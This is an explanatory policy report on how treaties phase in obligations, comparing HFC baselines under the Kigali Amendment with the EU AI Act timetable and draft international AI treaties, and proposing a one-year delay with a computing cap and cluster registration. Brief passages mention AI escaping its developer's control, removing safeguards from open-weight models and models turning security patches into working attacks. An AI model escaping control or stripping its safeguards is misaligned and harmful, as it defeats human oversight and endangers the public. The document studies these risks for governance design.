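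But there are innocent explanations for a peak in 2022. Factories and builders were recovering from the pandemic slowdown of 2020. Chinese manufacturers were also replacing R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, with HFC-32, which has about a third of its warming effect. IGSD reports that HFC-32 now dominates the Chinese market for room air conditioners because it is cheap and efficient. A factory that switched could sell more air conditioners while the total warming effect of its HFCs fell. The trade figures also include HCFCs and chemicals bought as raw materials, so they are only a rough guide to HFC stockpiling.

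China's 2024 output was 32 per cent below its baseline, but this does not prove that China had inflated the baseline either. The baseline includes an allowance for HCFCs, so it was higher than China's HFC output even in 2020–22. If all those HCFCs had been HCFC-22, the allowance would be about 620 million tonnes and average HFC output in 2020–22 would have been about 1,230 million tonnes, slightly less than in 2024. China also made HCFCs with less warming effect, so the allowance was probably smaller and the earlier HFC output higher. Output in 2024 was therefore between about the same as the 2020–22 average and a third below it.

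That range is compatible with some deliberate overproduction but not with a collapse after the baseline years. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how much gas Chinese producers and their customers stored. Whatever the cause, China could have made nearly 600 million tonnes more in 2024 and still met its limit, so the freeze was not yet forcing it to cut anything.

The figures from smaller countries look more suspicious, though they may have simpler causes. Côte d'Ivoire used just 2.7 million tonnes in 2024, but its baseline is 21.3 million tonnes, and the HCFC allowance can explain only a small part of that baseline. Its importers may have built up stocks, or someone may have made a mistake. Belize mistakenly reported about 1.14 million tonnes for 2021 and later asked to correct the figure to 112,000, which would lower its baseline.

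Mali has asked for a change in the other direction. It originally reported average HFC use of about 80,000 tonnes a year in 2020–22 and now says the average was about 1.17 million. It used 1.57 million tonnes in 2025 against a limit of 400,000, and this would slightly exceed even the higher limit that the revision would give it. The treaty's Implementation Committee, which examines such requests, was still considering this one in August 2026.

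Mali may well be right, since many countries began counting HFCs only recently. But once a limit applies, a government has a reason to find past use it missed. A late baseline therefore needs a committee to check revisions as much as it needs good reporting in the original years.

### India's baseline years and its 2026 order

India's baseline years end on 31 December 2026, so the full data will not be available until 2027. Developing countries other than China made about 85 million tonnes of HFCs in 2024, less than 7 per cent of China's output. Most of that 85 million tonnes was probably made in India. Even a large increase in India's baseline would add much less to world emissions than a small increase in China's.

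Indian companies are still adding capacity. On 28 December 2025, authorities in Rajasthan approved a plant that could make 10,000 tonnes of HFC-32 a year, according to Machinist's *Stallion India Fluorochemicals receives environmental clearance for R-32 plant in Rajasthan* (2025). Its full yearly output would have the warming effect of about 6.75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Running at full capacity throughout 2026, the plant would have raised India's baseline, which is a three-year average, by the equivalent of 2.25 million tonnes. The real effect must be smaller, because the approval came only four days before 2026 began.

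The plant is poor evidence that India is inflating its baseline, because a company could want to make more refrigerant just to meet India's growing demand for air conditioning. Domestic policy gives it another reason to build quickly.

On 1 April 2026, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change instructed the authorities that approve chemical plants to stop HFC expansion before the freeze. The order, *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026), allows no approvals for new capacity after 31 December 2027, and plants that already have approval may not begin production after that date. Companies that apply before then must promise to have the plant built and producing by the deadline. The order exempts HFCs made as raw material for other chemicals, as the Protocol does.

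The order, issued 21 months before India's 2028 freeze, shows that the country is preparing to meet it even while diplomats have been discussing a possible deferral. By setting a firm date, the ministry made it riskier for companies to invest in the hope that the freeze would be postponed. The ministry also gave up some of its own freedom to delay, though a later order could restore it.

But the order gives companies 21 months to expand and a reason to do so, since the ministry plans to consider the capacity operating on 1 January 2028 when it divides up permitted production. A company that opens a plant in 2027 cannot raise India's national baseline, because the baseline years will be over, but it may get a larger share of the national limit. Companies could each gain by building and together end up with more plants than they are allowed to use.

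Owners of these new plants cannot count on the Multilateral Fund to pay for converting them later, because the plants missed its Group 2 cut-off date of January 2024. That removes one reason to build, but companies could still build in the hope of a larger domestic quota.

India's output in 2027 may not clearly show whether companies inflated the baseline. If output fell as soon as the baseline years ended, while sales of air conditioners kept rising, companies had probably produced extra gas to raise the limit. But companies may also expand in 2027 to secure their shares under the quota plan, which could mask such a fall. Investigators will need figures on stocks and sales as well as production to tell the two motives apart.

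## AI laws and draft treaties: where obligations are already phased in

The European Union's AI Act phases in its duties, and in 2026 legislators postponed some of them. The Act allows extra time for particular duties and products, but not for particular countries. Proposals for an international AI treaty mostly rely on other inducements, such as access to computer chips.

### The AI Act's timetable

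The *EU AI Act* became law on 1 August 2024, and Article 113 spread its duties over the next three years. Bans on the most harmful practices came first, followed by duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules for "high-risk" AI were due last. They cover listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

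In July 2026 the European Union moved the dates for its high-risk AI obligations through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
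| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend any duty that already applied. The Omnibus also added a ban and gave companies only about four months to prepare for it. So the Union acted quickly on one harm while giving companies 16 more months on others.

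Developers of general-purpose models had an easier start in two ways. Their duties began in August 2025, but the article on fining them took effect a year later. They also have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply. Article 111, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets this later deadline. It is an ordinary grace period, except that it applies to models rather than states.

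The deadline for a given product is the same in every member state. It is also the same for foreign companies, because the Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Smaller firms get lower limits on fines and simpler paperwork, but their deadlines are the same.

The European Union did not phase in the AI Act's obligations to persuade anyone to join. A company that dislikes the Act can avoid it only by staying out of the European market. The timetable is therefore evidence about how well staged deadlines hold, but not about whether they attract reluctant states.

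### A "grace period" without an end

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when its high-risk rules begin. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit before then can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules. It loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design.

The EU calls this a grace period, but for most systems it has no end date, so it works more like an exemption. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

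Postponing the high-risk rules enlarged this exemption. A hiring system that first goes on sale in 2027 can now stay on the market unchanged indefinitely, whereas under the old dates it would have had to comply from the start. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027, much as importers had a reason to buy more HFCs in their countries' baseline years. Frequent software updates may limit the effect, depending on which changes regulators treat as significant.

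### Why the high-risk dates moved

The European Commission published the package containing the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for listed uses were due less than nine months later. The final text took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described as "the very last minute".

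The Union said it moved the dates back mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. It concluded that keeping the old dates would raise costs by more than it could justify.

Companies benefited from the postponement, but on this account it happened mainly because the public side had not finished its own preparations. The Montreal Protocol has a similar weakness, because a developing country that misses a limit can cite a shortage of promised funds. If an AI treaty gave a state five years to prepare and promised it testing methods or trained inspectors in the meantime, the state could use the same excuse if that help came late.

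The postponement also rewarded companies that had waited. A firm that paid to be ready by August 2026 spent the money 16 months earlier than it had to, while a competitor that did nothing lost little. Other firms may now put off preparing for the December 2027 deadline in the hope of another postponement. The Union has told the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time to avoid further delays, but the new deadlines could be postponed for the same reasons as the old ones.

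When Group 2 states raised the idea of a later freeze under the Kigali Amendment, they needed other members' consent and did not get it, but the EU's legislators could change their own dates by ordinary legislation. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest a deadline is more likely to hold when moving it requires the consent of the parties it would hurt.

### A draft treaty with one deadline for every member

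The most detailed draft AI treaty considered here gives every country the same deadline. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles and would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI.

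Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. No member could allow a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The upper limit is slightly below what developers had used to train models near the frontier in 2025.

Members would also have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored group of that size would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of training.

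Each member would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find, list and consolidate its chips. The draft has no article on how a state joins later, so on a literal reading, a state that joined in the second year would already have missed the deadline. The Montreal Protocol also gave late joiners less time, but within a ten-year delay. The draft's treatment of late joiners looks more like a gap that negotiators would have to fill.

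Scher and colleagues consider phasing in the chip rule by data centre size. Sites with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s might have to comply within ten days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. They say this could match the pace at which inspectors build capacity, but would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

Such a rule would, in effect, also give countries different start dates. A country whose largest data centre held 5,000 chips would start later than the United States or China, without any list of favoured states. The Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person sorted countries in a similar way, but here the start dates would differ by weeks.

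The draft also comes with a six-stage route to the treaty, offered as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. Other countries could disclose information voluntarily and use the bilateral arrangements as templates. The full limits would come in the fourth stage. The United States and China would start before other countries only on the steps leading up to the treaty, and everyone would have the same duties once it was in force.

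They want every country to join because a pause by some would only hand the lead to others. They estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both paused without binding anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Chips as the reward for joining

Scher and colleagues offer access to hardware rather than extra time to comply. Only members could own large groups of AI chips. Officials would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. The commentary on the draft describes this as a positive incentive to join. The arrangement closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties. Scher and colleagues would add economic sanctions where it was not enough. As a last resort, the draft would allow military action against any state, member or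 not, that was trying to build superintelligence.

They are more cautious about the machines that make chips, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Even a sale between members would therefore need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council. Heister saw the same danger in the ten-year delay.

The draft deals with that danger by penalizing withdrawal. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. By contrast, a country that left the Montreal Protocol after its grace period could keep the factories it had built in the meantime. If these terms could be enforced, they would supply much of the penalty that a grace period lacks. But a government determined to leave might also refuse to surrender its chips, and the authors note that sanctions did not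 stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

### Early exit instead of a late start

Agreements can also use time by letting states leave sooner. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit on training computation and asks when governments should relax it. In this scenario, the NATO members and China sign first and then press other countries to join.

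Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

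Those four months are based on construction times. Finke imagines that an outside country obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave the treaty in time to stay ahead.

Finke's recommended terms give no country later dates, but they greatly lower the cost of joining for every country. With a constant yearly cost c and a discount rate of 5 per cent, a ten-year delay reduces the present cost of a permanent commitment from 20c to about 12.3c, while a commitment that really ended after five years would cost only 4.3c. The treaty's benefits would also end, and the members might renew it. But on these figures, a five-year agreement is a bigger concession than the ten-year delay developing countries received in 1987.

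Grace periods also don't combine well with expiry dates. Finke's agreement would last at most seven years unless the members agreed on conditions for continuing, so a state with a ten-year grace period could belong to it for its whole duration without ever having to obey the limit.

Finke borrows from the ozone treaties but would impose limits sooner. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research before they agreed on specific cuts. Finke would set limits from the first day and research when to lift them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The same reasoning would count against giving individual states a long delay.

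### Thresholds that bind some countries first in practice

Many proposals regulate only the largest AI models, so countries without large developers would have little to do at first. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The lowest threshold they cite is 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft by Miotti and Wasil. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold 10,000 times as high.

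A threshold applies equally to all countries, but in practice it affects only those where companies train models above it. If Kenya has no such company, it can join without changing anything, and it would have to act only if one appeared. No one has to decide whether Kenya is a developing country. Unlike a grace period, this relief has no known end, since a country could stay below the threshold indefinitely or cross it next year.

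Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty of this kind. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because large projects may continue only while they pass the audits.

Views differ on which countries should come first. PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the European Union. Some proposals start with a treaty between two states because it may be easier to reach. These are practical arguments based on where companies develop frontier AI. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities would lead to much the same order, since those countries create most of the risk and have the most means to reduce it. It would also imply that they owe help to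 the others.

Most of the proposals also allow for the threshold to change, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want members to review it at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest a review as often as every couple of months. Kigali's negotiators could set percentages for 2047 in advance, but an AI timetable of that length would need a way to revise the quantities as well as the dates.

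### Framework conventions and the climate model

A framework convention, such as the UN climate convention of 1992, sets out general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals for a framework convention on AI.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue that separate treaties on each AI problem could fragment the law. They propose a single convention covering safety, research, technical standards and the sharing of benefits. Its duties could be precise where governments agreed and the technology was well understood, and looser elsewhere. To keep the convention from being too vague, they would list the expected protocols at the beginning, with timelines for negotiating them. They would encourage countries to join with economic inducements, such as access to markets and a share of AI's benefits.

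Those timelines are for negotiators and do not give some countries longer to comply than others. But the structure allows a kind of delay, because a state can join a convention and wait before accepting a protocol. That makes joining easy, but it gives the other members less assurance than a grace period would, since the waiting state has not promised to accept the protocol by any date.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a convention with nine possible protocols and three equally important aims: sharing the benefits of AI, dealing with its global risks, and making decisions that people around the world regard as legitimate. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a certain level of risk, and nobody could develop AI above a higher level until adequate safeguards existed.

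Robert Trager and colleagues would rely more on trade. An international organisation would certify countries that enforced common safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Their plan is closer to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, and a country that depended on foreign AI would face immediate pressure.

Other researchers doubt that governments can agree on a single treaty soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect different groups of states to join different initiatives, beginning with non-binding agreements and declarations. Like Huw Roberts and colleagues, they point to climate policy, where UN treaties exist alongside scientific panels, small groups of states and business coalitions. The review presents this comparison as being about how institutions can fit together, not which states owe more. Scholefield and colleagues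 leave global inequality out of their study because the safety proposals do not directly address it.

### What countries outside the leading group could bargain with

China and India could hold out in 1989 because they made their own CFCs, but most countries today import their AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of those chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues give these figures to show that monitoring is feasible, but the figures also suggest that a threat to withhold chips would work against most holdouts. The main exception is China, which has a growing chip industry, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty makes China a founding member.

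Countries outside the leading group would also have little formal power under that draft. The Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and amendments would take effect when its members agreed. Other states could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. In London in 1990, by contrast, developing countries gained a collective veto over changes to the ozone timetable. However, only council members would pay for the AI treaty's regular budget, so poorer countries would not have to contribute.

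The draft leaves room for more council members, and its drafters expect powerful states, or those with particular influence over AI, to negotiate for seats. A seat could therefore be an inducement for a few important holdouts to join, as extra time was at Kigali. It would offer nothing to the many countries that have neither chips nor frontier developers.

Countries with few AI chips might gain bargaining power over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, a group of chips too small to matter today would matter within a few years, and the leading states would need the cooperation of more countries. A government that expects this has a reason to wait for a better offer, unless the first treaty gives late joiners worse terms.

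## Which AI safety obligations could start later for some countries

No treaty has yet given any country a later deadline for an AI safety obligation, so the only guide is analogy: what made delay tolerable in the ozone treaty, and which AI obligations share those features. This is weak evidence, because the conditions come from a single success and there is no way to test which of them mattered. The analogy is more useful for identifying obligations that would be dangerous to delay than for showing that any delay is safe.

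### Five conditions that made delay tolerable for ozone

- Harm built up gradually. Each tonne of CFCs did a little damage, so governments had time to tighten the timetable as evidence came in.
- The recipients' share began small, at about 12 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986.
- Compliance became cheaper with time, at least for each machine, as companies elsewhere developed substitutes.
- Governments could measure and cap the activity in the meantime, because they had factory and customs records and a ceiling on use per person.
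- Trade rules limited relocation, because companies outside the treaty could not sell the controlled chemicals to its members.

The smuggling and the suspicious baselines show that none of these conditions held perfectly. The ozone layer could tolerate such lapses because a smuggled tonne did no more harm than a legal one. Where a single lapse could cause a disaster, the other four conditions would have to be met much more strictly.

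### Four duties tested against the conditions

The table applies the conditions to a state with no developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). The judgments are rough, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Duty | Harm gradual? | Small share at first? | Cheaper later? | Measured and capped meanwhile? | Relocation limited? | Room for delay |
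|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Mostly | Partly | Slightly | No | Yes | Short, for minor incidents |
| Evaluating models before release | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Only for having national evaluators |
| Registering large computing clusters | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | None for new clusters |
| Limits on training the most capable models | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | None |

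**Reporting incidents.** A government with this duty would tell other members when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. Delay would deprive the others of warnings. Most of that loss would be gradual, because regulators learn from many cases, but a missed warning about a model that escaped its developer's control could matter immediately. Countries given extra time would have a small share of only some kinds of incidents, since many happen wherever people use AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database already documents more than 1,000 cases. A late starter could copy other countries' forms, but reporting costs so little that waiting would save almost nothing. A cap on incidents during the delay would not work, because officials cannot count incidents that nobody reports. Few companies would move to a late-starting country to avoid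 filling in a form. The Montreal Protocol also suggests starting this duty early, since developing countries could lose their extra time if they failed to report their data.

**Evaluating models before release.** Evaluators test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. The harm from skipping these tests may come all at once, especially with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw such a model once it is released. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

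A state without frontier developers could wait to set up its own team of evaluators, provided that somebody else tests its models in the meantime. Such states release few frontier models, and a late starter can reuse tests that others have designed. Without interim testing, a developer could move to the exempt country and publish untested models from there. Trade rules would not prevent this, because the files would reach the rest of the world within minutes. Officials could cap the size of the models that companies may release untested, but a small company can adapt a powerful downloaded model with little computing of its own.

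**Registering large clusters.** Owners would declare where they keep large groups of AI chips. Most countries have few such clusters. An unregistered cluster does no harm until someone misuses it, but it could then train a dangerous model within weeks. Scher and colleagues expect chips to become harder to track as they spread, which would make later registration more difficult. Export controls can limit how many chips reach an exempt country, but without a register, other members cannot tell whether the chips are still there.

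Governments would also need the register to enforce every other limit, so delaying it would be like letting a country expand CFC production without reporting it.

Limits on training are poor candidates for a later start, because one run above the limit could produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Waiting also does not make the limit easier to obey. For a state with no frontier developer, a delay would lift the limit only in the early years, when obeying it would require no change.

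Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that meters built into chips, and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, do not yet exist in a form that a treaty could rely on. A developer can easily move its training to another country by renting computing there, without moving its staff, and only the supply of chips would limit this.

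### The case for extra time

Many governments would start with almost nothing in place. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) compared countries in the Global South, which are mostly developing, with those in the Global North. Where a southern country had a framework covering a policy area the index reviewed, it was non-binding in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent in the North. Northern countries also accounted for 67 of the 76 cases in which rules gained legal force between the 2024 and 2026 editions. The index covers AI policy broadly and does not count people who can test frontier models, so it is only indirect evidence of a shortage of evaluators.

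Rules aimed at the most capable models are rarer still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found none in South Africa, where the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. According to the same survey, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, imposes no duties specific to general-purpose models. A government that signed it would still have to build a system for evaluating those models.

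If a treaty required evaluations immediately, a state without evaluators might stay out, or it might join and approve whatever developers submitted. Extra time would let it train evaluators first. The risk in the meantime would be small as long as nobody in the country was developing frontier models.

Delaying the training limits would do little to persuade a state with no large AI developer to join, because it would gain nothing from the delay. The delay would appeal most to states that plan to train large models or host companies that do.

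### The case against it

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes how countries without leading developers can still affect how dangerous AI becomes. They might build supercomputers capable of training advanced models or host data centres that foreign developers use. Their own programmers might also fine-tune an open model (train it further for a new purpose). By 2023, India had deployed 18 supercomputers under a national programme.

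Abungu and colleagues' reasoning counts against exemptions. They quote Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's warning that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". They do not suggest that these countries' governments are reckless, and they want the countries to have more influence over AI governance.

Delaying obligations for many countries can be riskier when each might cause a catastrophe than when each adds a little to a gradual harm such as ozone depletion. If 100 exempt countries each produced 0.1 per cent of the world's CFCs, together they would cause 10 per cent of the damage. But if each of the 100 had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic AI model during the delay, the probability of at least one release would be 63 per cent.

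Harm could also follow a release quickly. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry more about open models that could help people make biological weapons. Ozone negotiators could tighten the rules when the damage turned out worse than expected, but Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe in this way.

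Developers already release powerful open-weight models from countries that the treaty would bind from the first day, so exempting a country with no AI industry would add little risk today. The exemption would matter more if the treaty worked. Once the leading countries stopped dangerous releases, a developer that still wanted to make one would have a strong reason to look for an exempt country.

### What two years means in AI

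Two years could be a long delay for AI, even compared with the Montreal Protocol's ten, because the computation used to train frontier language models is growing much faster than CFC use did. Developing countries' CFC use rose by about a quarter in the ten years or so after 1986. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by a quarter about every seven weeks.

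Developers also need less computation each year to train a model to a given level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the amount falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, and researchers have few models to compare.

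| Trend | Over one year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in frontier training | 5 times as much (range 4–6) | 25 times as much (16–36) |
| Computation needed to train to a given ability | 10 times less (range 2–50) | 100 times less (4–2,500) |
| Computing power bought per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times as much | 2.2 times as much |

The range in the first row comes from Epoch AI. Other estimates for the second row differ widely. Scher and colleagues at MIRI use a threefold yearly fall in their draft treaty, while another MIRI publication, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold, depending on how it combines the data. All these figures concern training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates the fall in the computation that a finished model needs to solve a given problem, which does not reduce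 the computation needed to train a new model.

Suppose the computing needed to train a model to some dangerous level of ability costs $100 million today. If the central estimates hold, it will cost about $6.7 million in a year and $450,000 in two. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the cost after two years will be $5 million, and at the bottom of Ho's range it will be $11 million. Staff and data would cost extra. Even on the slower estimates, a two-year delay could begin when only a few companies in the world can afford to train such a model and end when a medium-sized company in the exempt country can.

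These rates reflect progress without a treaty, so they may overstate progress under one. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data, including data that stronger models generate, and to methods that help most in very large training runs. If the leading developers stopped training larger models, late starters would have less to copy.

Another measure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. It is wider for cyberattack skills, at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If these gaps persist, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed model well within the first year of a two-year delay, and an exempt country could keep releasing better ones for more than a year after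 that.

Two years is also long enough to build a large data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest today, takes roughly two years to build, and Finke cites a plan to do it in 12 months. A company could therefore build in an exempt country, train a model there and release it before the duty began.

### A design for a one-year delay

The safest arrangement would delay as little as possible. For example, a treaty could adopt the draft limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) for any training run and give states without a frontier developer one extra year to set up their own evaluators and a full system for reporting minor incidents. Those states would still have to report serious incidents from the first day.

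**A computing cap.** During that year, no company may train a model in the country with more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general limit. The cap serves the same purpose as the 0.3-kilogram ceiling. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold over the year, a model trained at the cap will by then be as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP now, so the country will never exceed what the treaty allowed everyone at the start. If it falls fiftyfold, the top of Ho's range, the model would match one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026.

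The cap on training computation would not stop a company from fine-tuning a powerful downloaded model, because the extra training may take very little computation. Counting the original training as well would fix this, but it would also stop local companies from adapting Kimi K2.5 for harmless purposes. A less restrictive rule would require an outside test before anyone releases an adapted version of a model that large.

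**The delay should be short and fixed**, because errors in the estimate compound over time. After two years under the same cap, the central estimate rises to the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP today, and the top of the range rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶, half the computation used for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists. The one-year delay should run from a date set in the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay did.

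Until a state has its own evaluators, an international body would test any model that needs it and train local staff. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty already provides for such testing by officials of the treaty's technical body, in its own facilities or at monitored sites, without giving other governments access to the model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests basing help with evaluation on the World Health Organization's support for national health systems and the World Trade Organization's technical assistance, with money from funds set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks.

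Outside testing also weakens the excuse that promised aid fell short, because the international body keeps testing if the training arrives late. The state might dislike having foreigners examine its companies' models, which would give it a reason to finish on time.

**New large clusters get no extra time.** Owners must register any new group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s before switching it on. Owners of existing clusters have the draft treaty's 120 days to register. Without the rule for new clusters, companies could rush to build before the year ended, as Indian companies may do before the HFC freeze.

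Registration alone would not be enough to enforce the cap. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 of them could pass the cap of 10²³ in little more than a day. Inspectors would also have to check how owners used their chips. Even 16 H100s, which nobody has to register, could reach the cap in about ten weeks. With a lower registration threshold, unregistered chips would take longer to reach the cap, but many more owners with no interest in frontier AI would have to register.

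In the eighth month of the delay, the technical body reports on how fast training has become more efficient, what the state has built and whether its evaluators are ready. Members then have four months to act before the delay expires, about as long as the fastest frontier data centres take to build. They can lower the cap or end the delay early by majority vote, but extending it requires every member's consent. The review conferences in Scher and colleagues' draft would come too late, since the first would meet two years after the delay had ended.

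The design gives a reluctant state a fairly short delay on duties that would not have burdened it very much. The main inducements to join are help with evaluation and continued access to chips, both of which the state would lose if it broke the cap. The delay mostly lets a government join before it is ready to do everything the treaty requires.

### If the reluctant state is a leading developer

The computing cap is the first part that would not work. Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much computing as the cap allows, so a country that leads in AI development would have to cut back more sharply during its grace period than after it. Raising the cap to the country's current level would make it acceptable, but would also permit the training that the treaty was meant to stop.

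The one-year term fails too, because the other leading country would have to hold back while its rival went ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. A one-year grace period would therefore eliminate the whole lead. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Finke puts the real gap between the United States and China at about seven months.

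A leader that is overtaken may regain the lead. In one version of Gan's model, the follower passes a leader that stays paused for three years, but the leader restarts with far more research capacity and reaches the most advanced level first. Gan chose how much governments value winning and avoiding disaster, so the exact number of months illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting events. It would still be hard to persuade a government to accept a year of one-sided restraint based on such a model.

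A country that already employs skilled evaluators would gain little from help with evaluation, but it might gain more from joint safety work. Gan finds that if both countries pause and each can verify that the other is doing the same amount of safety research, the pause remains worthwhile for both until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

A single review would also come too late. Even while both countries pause, their stocks of chips keep growing, so either could advance faster if it cheated. In Gan's model, the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The members would need to detect violations and respond to them increasingly quickly.

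The rule that new clusters get no extra time is the only term that becomes more useful when the reluctant state is a leading developer, because it limits how far that state can pull ahead. Such a state would probably also resist this term most.
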